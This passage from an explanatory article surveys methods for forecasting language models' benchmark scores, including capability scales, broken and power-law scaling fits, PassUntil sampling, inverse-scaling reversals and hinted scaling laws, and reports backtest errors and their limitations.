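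They divided the models into four groups by release date and predicted each group from the earlier ones. When they knew a new model's PC-1, they predicted its score on a benchmark left out of the scale with a root-mean-square error of 6.8 points. The error was 8.0 points with the Elo rating, 10.2 with scaled compute and 14.6 with the release date.

A forecaster does not have a future model's PC-1 or Elo rating, so Pimpale and colleagues also tested complete forecasts, in which a straight line predicts the rating and a logistic curve converts it into a score. These errors, in points, are for the leading models only:

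| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave the best predictions here, probably because it reflects better training methods as well as growing compute. The test includes few leading models, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. A developer also can't use release date to predict how much a larger version of the same model would gain.

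In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI builds a capability scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, because overlapping sets of tests connect them. Its formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply the score rises. When C equals D, the score is 50 percent.

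The argument for the logistic link starts with a score that rises in proportion to capability, except that it stays at 0 while the test is too hard and at 100 once the test is too easy. The graph is flat, then slopes upward, then is flat again, with two sharp corners. Real tests mix easier and harder questions, so the corners should be rounded, and a logistic curve is a simple way to round them. The more the questions differ in difficulty, the more gradual the climb and the smaller α is.

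This makes an S-shaped curve plausible but doesn't favor the logistic over the many other curves that also round off the corners. The formula also leaves out the points that models earn by guessing on multiple-choice tests.

Epoch AI sets WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 to fix the scale. GPT-4's estimated capability is 1.60, for which the formula gives a WinoGrande score of 83 percent, compared with OpenAI's reported 87.5 percent. Within a model family, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 to capability, averaged over three generations of Llama models. Putting that line into the formula gives a logistic curve in log compute, the kind Finnveden and Owen fitted directly.

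A single number for a model's ability doesn't show which kinds of task it is better or worse at. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. It is also hard to estimate how difficult a new benchmark is while every model scores near zero on it, and Epoch AI thinks its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high.

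### Broken neural scaling laws

All of the curves so far have a fixed overall shape. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible one, adapted from a formula used in astrophysics. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A broken neural scaling law joins several of these lines with bends, called breaks. With one break, it is

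y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is usually an error rate or a loss, and x is the number of parameters, the compute or the amount of data. The constant a is the value that y approaches as x grows without limit, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the slope of the first line. The break comes at x = d and changes the slope by c₁. A smaller f makes the bend sharper. Each further break adds another bracketed factor with its own three constants. Unlike a logistic curve, a broken law can rise and then fall.

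The table below shows the effect of f on accuracy, in percent, in an invented example. The error rate starts at 100 percent, the break is at 10 billion parameters, and beyond it the error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of model size (a = 0, b = 1, c₀ = 0, c₁ = 0.5).

| Parameters | Sharp break (f = 0.1) | Gradual break (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 billion | 0.0 | 4.7 |
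| 10 billion | 3.4 | 29.3 |
| 100 billion | 68.4 | 69.8 |
| 1 trillion | 90.0 | 90.0 |

The two curves nearly agree from 100 billion parameters on. With the gradual break, models of up to 1 billion parameters already show some progress, but with the sharp break, their scores show no sign of the later improvement.

Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit in an experiment on four-digit addition. They trained more than 1,000 copies of a very small transformer at each of many training-set sizes. The break came at about 415 examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only if they included runs with at least 720. When they instead used noise-free data generated from the fitted formula, they still needed points up to about 415. Training more copies would therefore reduce the noise but could not reveal a sharp break well beyond the data.

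Predictions are better when the data include the break. The broken law extrapolated more accurately than four simpler formulas on 15 of the 20 language curves in an existing collection. Only ten of those 20 curves show benchmark scores, and all ten come from a single model size, 262 million parameters, trained on increasing amounts of text. The broken law was the most accurate on seven of the ten, but it had the largest error of the five formulas on one version of a unit-conversion task.

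Caballero and colleagues also used the scores of the seven smaller GPT-3 models to predict some of the largest model's scores. A law with one break has six constants, so seven points leave little data for checking the fit. They acknowledge that their examples are ones where seven points were enough, and that many other tasks were too noisy. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) objects more generally to methods that return a single best curve, because such extrapolations are inherently uncertain.

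### A power law for log accuracy

Krajewski and colleagues tested whether a simpler formula could do as well. They trained a ladder of models on one recipe, with 20 tokens per parameter, and fitted

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is the score after normalising for chance, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula has two constants instead of six and needs no estimate of the loss.

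The power law also gives an S-shaped curve, but an asymmetrical one. With α = 0.2, going from 10 to 50 percent takes 2.6 tenfold increases in compute, while going from 50 to 90 percent takes 4.1. On a logistic curve from 0 to 100 percent, both take the same number. The power law therefore avoids one of the objections to Finnveden's logistic curves, which was that they are symmetrical.

For the backtest, they fitted both formulas to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. The mean error was 2.0 points for the power law and 2.5 for a broken law with one break. Each formula was more accurate on six benchmarks, so the power law's lower mean error comes from avoiding large misses. On ARC-Easy, for example, it was off by 1.9 points and the broken law by 5.6. Both did worst on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, where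 the power law was off by 5.6 points and the broken law by 8.1.

In a separate comparison, Krajewski and colleagues tried the usual two-stage method, which predicts the loss on the correct answers and then uses that loss to predict the score. Its mean error was 4.4 points with a straight line in the second stage and 4.7 with a logistic curve, compared with 1.5 for the power law and 2.0 for the broken law. They attribute the two-stage method's larger errors to small mistakes in the predicted loss that grow when it is converted to a score.

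One advantage of going through the loss is that it can handle models with different ratios of tokens to parameters. Krajewski and colleagues extended their own formula to do the same:

−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

They fitted this version without the runs above 6 × 10²¹ operations or those with the highest ratio, 160 tokens per parameter. Its mean error on the excluded runs was 1.8 points.

These are the most encouraging results for predicting a larger model's scores, but the conditions were favourable. A factor of 6.7 is less than a tenfold increase, the largest model has 17 billion parameters, and every model in the main test shares a recipe and a mixture of training text. The power-law fit also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. Fits became unreliable below a certain amount of compute, which differs between benchmarks.

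### Predicting the rest of a training run

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trains a neural network, NeuNeu, to predict scores instead of choosing a formula. The training data are score histories from 144 training runs, with 66 tasks per run, of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. For a new run, NeuNeu takes the scores from the first 20 percent of training and the probability the model gave to each of 256,000 tokens of text. It then predicts the scores for the remaining 80 percent.

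Its mean error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves fitted separately to each task. The tests included Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. The logistic and broken laws had errors about four times as large on these less familiar models as on new runs of familiar ones.

The researchers gave the logistic and broken laws an advantage by supplying the true average loss at each later point in training, which a real forecaster would have to predict. But NeuNeu also had an advantage, because it used the new run's own early scores, while the logistic curve for a task was the same for every run. These early scores seem to account for much of the difference between NeuNeu and the logistic curve. A version of NeuNeu that used early scores but no token probabilities had an error of 2.1 points on MMLU, compared with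 2.0 for the full version and 3.6 for the logistic curve. Adding token probabilities helped more on HellaSwag, reducing the error from 0.9 to 0.5 points.

NeuNeu is therefore useful for a developer who has already started a training run. In 76.6 percent of comparisons between two model configurations, it correctly predicted which would finish with the higher score. The researchers did not test whether it could use finished smaller models to predict the scores of a larger model that has not yet produced any.

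### The best models at each level of compute

Most models that people use have had further training after pre-training, for example on instructions or on human ratings. This post-training varies a lot between developers, so models with the same pre-training compute can score very differently. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimated an upper boundary instead of an average. At each level of compute, 98 percent of post-trained models should score below it:

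boundary = y₀ + H / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute, y₀ is the curve's floor, H is how far the curve rises above that floor, and a and β set the position and steepness of the rise. At 10²⁴ operations, the boundary is 54 percent on the hardest level of MATH and 83 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

Zhang and colleagues sorted thousands of models from a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the boundary to the models in one period and tested it on those in the next. The boundary was meant to have 98 percent of models below it. With a logistic curve, the share of newer models below the boundary missed that target by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a more flexible curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

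A flat line does fairly well by this measure because most models score far below the boundary wherever it is drawn. The results still favour the logistic curve, but the 2.2 is an error in the share of models, so it does not directly measure how far off the predicted boundary was in score.

The boundary largely stayed valid for newer models on four of the six benchmarks. On the MATH problems it kept rising, so models from later periods reached higher scores with the same pre-training compute. Zhang and colleagues suggest updating the boundary when too many new models exceed it. They tested newer models only within the range of compute that the older ones covered, so the backtest shows how long a boundary stays valid but gives no evidence about larger models.

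### Why the errors are not directly comparable

Ranking the methods by their published errors would put very different tests on one list:

| Study | What the researchers predicted | Distance from the fitted data | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2023) | Average scores of models with more compute | 10 times the compute | 6 points, mean |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Leading models in the next group by release date | Varies | 8.2 points, root mean square |
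| Krajewski and colleagues | Larger models with the same recipe | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 points, mean |
| *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* | The last 80 percent of a training run | Up to 5 times the compute | 1.99 points, mean |
| Zhang and colleagues | Share of newer models below a boundary | None in compute | 2.2 points of coverage |

The choice of error measure alone can change the ranking. If a method misses five scores by 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11 points, its mean error is 3 points but its root-mean-square error is 5, because squaring gives large misses more weight. Caballero and colleagues measured errors in the logarithm of the score or loss, which can't be converted into points without the original values.

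Researchers also differ in which data they hide. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* reports that a neural network explained more than 95 percent of the variation in BIG-Bench scores. The researchers hid a random selection of scores, so for each hidden score the network could learn from the same model's scores on other tasks and from similar models' scores on the same task. Predicting a hidden score this way is much easier than extending a curve to a model larger than any in the data.

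A small error may also just mean that the scores barely changed. Many of the models in the NeuNeu comparison were small, and always guessing the average score from the training data gave an error of only 3.9 points on MMLU. Even with the true future loss, the logistic curves were off by 3.6 points, which is less than Epoch AI's 6 but only 0.3 points better than that guess.

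## Forecasting scores when small models score near zero

Forecasters can extend a score curve only after some models' scores have begun to rise. If every small model gets almost everything wrong, very different curves fit the data equally well. The table shows two invented logistic curves from 0 to 100 percent. The gentle one has k = 1 and a midpoint at 10²⁶ operations, and the steep one has k = 5 and a midpoint at 10²².

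| Training compute | Gentle curve | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.09 | 0.00003 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 10²¹ | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10²² | 1.8 | 50 |
| 10²³ | 4.7 | 99.3 |

Up to 10²¹ operations, the two curves differ by less than one correct answer on a 250-question test. At 10²³ operations, one curve is at 5 percent and the other is at 99 percent.

Researchers can let small models attempt each question many times, which can reveal a success rate of one in a thousand or less. They can also give small models help until they start to succeed, then estimate how a larger model would do without help.

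### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding

OpenAI used models' repeated attempts at programming problems to forecast how well GPT-4 would do on them. The problems came from HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. A program counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's automatic checks, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that are correct.

OpenAI found that pass rates approximately followed a power law:

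−(average of ln p) = α / C^k

Here p is the pass rate on one problem, C is training compute, α and k are positive constants, and the average is over the problems. OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates on individual problems. Krajewski and colleagues later used a similar formula but took the logarithm of the whole benchmark's score. Suppose k is 0.1 and a small model's average ln p is −2.3, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 10 percent. With 1,000 times the compute, the average would rise to −1.15 and the typical pass rate to 32 percent.

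OpenAI fitted the law to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It recorded its forecasts before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began. The published chart shows GPT-4 almost exactly on the predicted curve.

That chart covers only the third-easiest of six groups of problems. OpenAI sorted the problems into these groups by how well smaller models did on them, after setting aside the 15 hardest. According to OpenAI, the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

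The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single hard problem that a small model never solves would make that model's average useless. OpenAI therefore restricted the fit to problems that every model in it had solved at least once, given a large number of attempts. OpenAI hypothesizes that the law also holds for the other problems, but small models provide the least evidence for forecasting results on those.

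An accurate forecast of the average logarithm of the pass rate also does not determine the average pass rate. Pass rates of 30 and 30 percent on two problems have the same average logarithm as 90 and 10 percent, but the average pass rate is 30 percent in the first case and 50 percent in the second. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 67.0 percent on HumanEval as a whole, but gives no forecast of that number.

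Nobody outside the company can reproduce the forecast. OpenAI's chart gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and Berti and colleagues note that the method remains undisclosed.

### A trend that reversed

On one task in the same report, Hindsight Neglect, a forecast from smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction of change. The task won a prize in a public contest for tests on which larger models do worse. The contest, described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11.

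Each question in Hindsight Neglect describes a bet and its result, and asks whether the person made the right decision. The prompt first gives ten solved examples, in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. In the final question, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. For example, David has a 94 percent chance of losing $50 and a 6 percent chance of winning $5, takes the bet, and wins. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so the right answer is no. But the examples also fit a simpler rule, that a decision was right if the person won, which gives the answer yes.

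The contest's models started near the chance level of 50 percent and fell below it at around 10²² operations. GPT-4 did well, reversing the trend. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already reported a similar reversal in Google's PaLM models. The table gives the PaLM models' accuracy in percent, first with the contest's prompt and then with a prompt that also demonstrates step-by-step reasoning.

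| PaLM model | Training compute | Contest prompt | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 46.7 | 54.9 |
| 8 billion | 3.7 × 10²² | 20.0 | 56.5 |
| 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 44.8 | 90.8 |
| 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 88.3 | 97.1 |

Someone who had seen only the two smallest models' scores would have predicted a further fall. On 315 questions, a score of 20 percent is more than ten standard errors below chance, so sampling noise does not explain the drop.

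Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that the prompt contains an easier "distractor" task, noticing how the bet turned out. In their explanation, small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the easier task and so get the real one wrong, while large models work out what the bet was worth. The researchers call this speculative and did not test it. The last column is consistent with their explanation, because the dip disappears when the models write out their reasoning, but it also shows that the dip depends on the prompt.

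GPT-4's result is weak evidence on its own that size reversed the trend, because McKenzie and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI had tested a version with further training on human ratings. The PaLM results are better evidence, since those models differ mainly in size and amount of training. Of the eleven prize-winning tasks, PaLM's scores fell and then rose on six, kept falling on four and rose throughout on one.

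A logistic curve or a simple power law can only rise or only fall, so neither can describe Hindsight Neglect, where scores fell and then rose as models grew. Measuring the small models more precisely would not have helped, because their scores really were getting worse.

### Sampling until something works

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, published a method for measuring very low pass rates that others can repeat. Their procedure, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until r of them are correct. If that takes K attempts, the estimated pass rate is

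PU = r / K

They set r to 1 or 2 to save computation, and capped attempts at 10,000 per problem on HumanEval and 100,000 on the other tasks.

The estimate is the most likely pass rate given the data, but with such a small r it is too high on average. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 1,000. With r = 1, the estimates average about 7 in 1,000, because an occasional early success produces a very high estimate. With r = 2, they average about 2 in 1,000. A larger r would reduce this bias but require more attempts.

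Hu and colleagues then fitted

PU = e^(−c/N^α)

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants. The formula follows from the same reasoning as Schaeffer and colleagues' account of exact match, provided that the loss on every token of the right answer falls towards zero as the same power of N.

To test the formula, they trained two series of seven models, from about 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and one on code mixed with other text. In each series, they fitted the formula to the six smaller models and used it to predict the largest model's pass rate. They did this once using the average pass rate on a test, and once by fitting each problem separately and then averaging the predictions. The table shows pass rates in percent.

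| Test | Measured | Predicted from the average | Predicted problem by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code models | 5.990 | 6.550 | 5.987 |
| HumanEval, mixed models | 4.279 | 5.191 | 4.402 |
| Date Understanding, mixed models | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Emoji Movie, mixed models | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.311 |

Hu and colleagues emphasize the first row, where the problem-by-problem prediction was off by 0.05 percent of the measured value. The same method was off by 1.7 to 19 percent on the other three rows. The simpler method did better on Emoji Movie, which asks models to name a film from a series of emojis.

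Fitting each problem separately helps because pass rates rise at very different speeds. On one HumanEval problem, the pass rate rose from 0.4 percent for the smallest model to 80 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On another, the three smallest models never succeeded, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded 0.8 percent of the time. Averaging the two would hide the progress on the second. For problems with too few successes to fit, Hu and colleagues instead predicted the loss on the correct answer and converted it into a pass rate using the relation they had measured on easier problems.

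The predictions cover only a small increase in scale. The largest model has 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.5 times the compute, and it still failed at least 94 percent of the time on every test in the table. The experiment shows that small models make regular progress that ordinary scoring doesn't detect, but not how far ahead researchers can use that progress to predict a useful score. Hu and colleagues did not test models of 10 billion parameters or more.

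### Abilities that speed up

Some tasks did not follow the formula even when Hu and colleagues measured them this finely. They gave the models eight tasks with unusual patterns, such as rewriting "2015-10-22" as "!10!22!2015!" after four examples. On five, performance improved faster with size than the formula allows. On the other three, the smallest one or two models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts per question. Each task had only 20 questions, so these curves are less certain than those for HumanEval.

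Having to get several steps right in a row cannot explain the acceleration. If each step follows the formula with its own α, the steps with a high α improve quickly at first, but the slowest-improving step eventually limits performance on the complete task. The task's curve therefore rises more slowly than the formula predicts.

Hu and colleagues propose instead that a model contains several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can solve the task, and that a different one takes over as the model grows. The table shows an invented example with the pass rates of two circuits, in percent. The first starts out better than the second but improves more slowly as the model grows.

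| Parameters | Slow-improving method | Fast-improving method | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.05 | almost 0 | 0.05 |
| 100 million | 0.25 | 0.0006 | 0.25 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 billion | 2.3 | 30 | 30 |

Someone who measured the two smallest models perfectly would see only the slow method and would predict a score of 2.3 percent for the largest model instead of 30 percent.

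Curves that assume two circuits fit the eight tasks better, but they also have more constants to adjust. Hu and colleagues call their test of the idea superficial, and they did not look for the circuits inside the models. If the idea is right, finer measurement of small models cannot rule out a later acceleration.

PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements. Guessing can also be a problem with written answers. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of 50 Emoji Movie questions because the film's title was a common word, such as "it", which a small model might write by accident. PassUntil also takes a lot of computation when pass rates are low. At a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, one success takes an average of 100,000 attempts.

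### Making the test easier

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give models help instead of more attempts. They turn a benchmark into a series of easier versions, each with a hint level H. At H = 0 the models get no help, so the benchmark is the original one. They tried three kinds of hint.

Truncation puts the beginning of a correct worked solution into the prompt. At H = 0.3, for example, the prompt includes the first 30 percent of the solution, and the model has to finish the problem.

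Masking shows the whole solution but replaces randomly chosen words with a placeholder. At H = 0.3, 30 percent of the words are visible. For both methods, the researchers removed the final answer from the solution so that models could not copy it.

Logit mixing uses a second, stronger model as a teacher. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw number, or logit, and higher numbers become higher probabilities. Logit mixing adds the two models' numbers together:

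mixed logit = model's logit + H × teacher's logit

The program picks a token using the mixed logits, adds it to both models' text, and repeats. Suppose the correct next token is "12". The model gives "12" a logit of 2 and "15" a logit of 3, while the teacher gives them 5 and 1. If these were the only two tokens, the model alone would pick "12" 27 percent of the time at the standard sampling setting. That rises to 50 percent at H = 0.25 and 95 percent at H = 1. At very high H, the teacher's logits almost entirely determine the answer.

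The main experiment used Delphi, a series of models that the open-source Marin project trained with the same recipe. Marin trained models at ten levels of compute from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations, and van Adrichem and colleagues added two more levels in between. The largest model has 25 billion parameters. According to the model card for one of the smaller models, marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin predicted the largest model's loss to within 0.2 percent. But benchmark scores stay near chance for models trained with less than about 10²¹ operations.

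The benchmark was 256 of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Without hints, the Delphi models scored near zero up to 10²² operations. When they saw half the words of each solution, every model at or above 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7 percent. Scores rose smoothly as the models saw more of each solution, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones.

### One formula for size and help

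The forecast comes from fitting a single formula to all the scores, with and without hints:

score = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(b₁C + b₂H + b₃))

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, or of the parameter count for models whose compute is unknown, and H is the hint level. The other six symbols are constants to fit:

- F is the floor, the lowest score the formula can give.
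- L is the level from which the S-shaped part of the curve rises. (It has nothing to do with loss here.)
- A is the ceiling.
- b₁ sets how much a tenfold increase in scale helps.
- b₂ sets how much one unit of hint helps.
- b₃ shifts the whole curve towards larger or smaller models.

The function σ is the logistic curve, and "max" means the larger of the two values. The score therefore stays at F until the S-curve rises above it.

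Setting H to zero and C to the larger model's compute gives the forecast for an unaided score. The term b₂H disappears, leaving an ordinary logistic curve with a floor. The hinted scores help to determine b₁, b₃ and the ceiling, which can't be estimated from unaided scores that are all zero.

In the following invented example, F and L are 0, A is 100 percent, b₁ is 1.5, b₂ is 6 and b₃ is −35.5. The forecaster has tested only the first three models.

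| Training compute | No hint (H = 0) | Half hint (H = 0.5) | Full hint (H = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.02 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.1 | 1.8 | 27 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.4 | 7.6 | 62 |
| 10²³ | 27 | 88 | 99 |

The no-hint column is almost all zeros for these three models, but the full-hint column has a clear trend. Converting its scores with ln(score / (1 − score)) gives −2.5, −1.0 and 0.5, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5. At 10²⁰ operations, going from a half hint to a full hint adds 3, so a full hint adds 6 compared with no hint. Removing the hint therefore lowers the 0.5 at 10²⁰ by 6, and three more tenfold increases in compute add 4.5. The predicted unaided score at 10²³ operations is −1 on this scale, or 27 percent.

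In this example, a full hint has the same effect as four tenfold increases in compute (b₂/b₁ = 4). The formula assumes that this ratio is the same for small and large models and at every hint level.

### The GSM8K forecast

Van Adrichem and colleagues got their best GSM8K results with logit mixing. The teacher was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose prompt included the worked solution and asked it to solve the problem another way.

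The formula, using only Delphi models of up to 10²⁰ operations, predicted the 25.9 percent score of the model with 10²³ operations to within 3 percentage points. A standard logistic curve, fitted to the same models' unaided scores, gave a prediction 13 points too low. Its prediction was still 12 points too low when the researchers added models of up to 10²² operations, a tenth of the target's compute.

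Results were similar when the fit used different numbers of the smaller models. Across nine such fits, the average error was 3.3 points. The largest error was 6.6 points, which occurred when the biggest model in the fit had 0.03 percent of the target model's compute.

The standard logistic is easy to beat here because it has almost nothing to fit. A better comparison is the two-stage method, which here first predicts the loss on the correct solutions and then converts that loss to a score. When the researchers fitted both stages to the small models alone, the method predicted a score of almost zero for every larger model, because the second stage had only near-zero scores to learn from. Marin had avoided this by fitting the second stage to other developers' stronger models. That helped, but small errors in the predicted loss still led to large errors in the score. This approach is also no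 use to a developer whose planned model will be better than any public one.

Marin had originally trained one model at most levels of compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained more, so that every level below 10²³ had three models with different random seeds, which reduced the average error from 10.2 points to 3.3. A developer would therefore have to train several copies of each small model. This is practical when the large run uses a thousand times more compute, but three copies may not be enough on tasks where runs split into separate groups, as Zhao and colleagues found for long sums.

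The largest model has only one seed, so another run of the same size might have scored somewhat above or below 25.9 percent. Its score is also low, so the test provides little evidence about how accurate the forecasts are for high scores. With logit mixing, the ceiling A mainly reflects how well the teacher does. The same A caps the forecast for unaided models, so the formula cannot predict that a large model will do much better than the teacher.

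### The wider test

The other tests used four published families of assistant models: Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 from Alibaba, and Gemma-3 from Google. Each family had five or six sizes, measured by parameter count. The benchmarks were 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard academic questions.

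For these families, the researchers averaged the masking and truncation forecasts. The median error across GSM8K, AIME and HLE was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard logistic. The most extreme case was Qwen2.5 on AIME. The standard logistic, fitted to the two smallest models, predicted nearly 100 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12 percent. The hinted forecast was off by 3.0 points.

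The average forecast beat the standard curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. The comparisons come from five pairs of a model family and a benchmark, with different numbers of small models in the fit, so they are not independent tests.

The choice of model families and benchmarks also favours forecasting with hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues left a family-benchmark pair out of the main results if every model scored zero without hints, or if every model scored above zero. The main results cover Delphi on GSM8K, Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 on AIME, and Qwen3.5 and Qwen3 on HLE. Results for Qwen3 on AIME, and for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on HLE, are in an appendix, and the researchers did not run Qwen3.5 on AIME. This is a reasonable way to study scores that start at zero and then rise, but it means the standard curve's 21-point error comes from cases where the curve has the least information to fit. On benchmarks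 where scores have already started to rise, such as those Krajewski and colleagues tested, ordinary fits were off by only a few points.

Because the pairs that stay at zero are left out, the main results also don't show how often the method would predict a rise that never comes. The researchers consider prediction trivial for these pairs, but a forecaster does not know in advance that the largest model will fail too. Qwen2.5 on HLE is close to such a case. All six sizes score between 2.1 and 3.2 percent, and the largest scores lower than four of the smaller ones.

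### Which hints carry information

A hint is useful for forecasting only if it helps a nearly capable model more than a hopeless one. Suppose instead that the program submits the correct answer with probability H and otherwise lets the model try. At H = 0.5, every model that can't solve any problem scores 50 percent, however close it is to succeeding. Van Adrichem and colleagues prove that scores from such a scheme contain no information beyond the unaided scores.

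Extra attempts meet this condition. The researchers also treated the number of attempts as a hint, with one unit of H for each doubling, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. This method generally beat the standard curve but did worse than masking and truncation together.

Masking and truncation both have weaknesses on GSM8K. Delphi models trained with less than 10²² operations scored at most 12 percent with truncation, even when they saw the whole solution except the answer, so they could make little use of the help. When the target model had more than ten times the compute of the fitted models, forecasts were much too low with masking alone and much too high with truncation alone. Averaging the two forecasts worked well because their errors partly cancelled, which may not happen on another benchmark.

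Logit mixing gave better forecasts on Delphi, but it needs a teacher that is clearly stronger and uses the same tokenizer. Delphi uses Llama 3's tokenizer, so a Llama model could be the teacher. For the other families, the researchers had to use a larger model from the same family. Its solutions often referred explicitly to the "hint", and the forecasts were poor.

With Qwen2.5, mixing even reversed the order of the models at medium hint levels, so that smaller ones scored higher. Small models are less sure of their next token, so the same H gives the teacher more influence over them. At H = 1, when the teacher and the model being tested preferred different tokens, the teacher's choice ranked first 51 percent of the time for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 37 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely fixed the order and reduced the forecasting error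 from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the researchers chose this correction after seeing the problem.

### Somebody has to know the answer

Van Adrichem and colleagues needed a correct worked solution to every problem for all three kinds of hint. GSM8K comes with solutions. For AIME and HLE, the researchers had leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI write solutions, kept those with the right answer, and had a model remove the answer from each. A search for leaks found that 4 of 600 AIME solutions and 2 of 1,760 HLE solutions still revealed the answer.

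Van Adrichem and colleagues kept an HLE question only if a leading model could produce a correct solution to it. The method can therefore forecast when a smaller or cheaper model will gain an ability that some person or model already has, but not when models will solve problems that nobody can solve yet. They expect suitable benchmarks to become harder to build as models improve.

Long tasks for AI agents would be an important use, because repeated sampling is expensive there. One attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack test costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model. At $3,000 each, the 100,000 attempts that Hu and colleagues allowed per question would cost $300 million. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying the first part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish, but they have not tested this.

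### Does help always trade for size at the same rate?

The formula assumes a constant exchange rate between model size and hint level, which is only approximately right. If the rate were exactly constant, then on a chart of model size against hint level, the combinations that give the same score would form a straight line, and the lines for different scores would be parallel. The measured lines are nearly parallel for logit mixing on Delphi, but for masking they flatten out among the smaller models when scores are low, which is the region a forecaster has to rely on.

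Fit errors show the same difference. With logit mixing, the single formula was off by an average of 1.7 points, no worse than separate curves for every model and hint level. With masking, the single formula was off by 3.1 points and the separate curves by 1.8. With truncation, the errors were 3.3 and 1.6 points.

A small departure from the constant rate can change a forecast a lot. Suppose the first half of the hint in the invented example above is worth 4 instead of 3, while the second half is still worth 3. The true unaided score at 10²³ operations would then be 12 percent instead of 27. The only sign of this in the small models' unaided scores would be that the model with 10²⁰ operations scores 0.15 percent instead of 0.4. Nobody would notice that difference on GSM8K, where Delphi models below 10²² operations already score 0.5 to 2 percent without help.

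A test with hints may also measure a slightly different skill from the original. Van Adrichem and colleagues used 4,096 attempts per problem to establish the true order of seven models that scored between 0.06 and 0.81 percent on AIME. A single attempt per problem, with partial solutions of varying length as hints, recovered that order about as well as five attempts without hints. Agreement with the true order was best when the models saw 70 percent of each solution, and it dropped sharply when they saw all of it. With only the final step left, the test may measure how well a model reads a solution more than how well it finds one. On HLE, agreement kept improving up to the full solution, so the best hint level has to be found separately for each benchmark.
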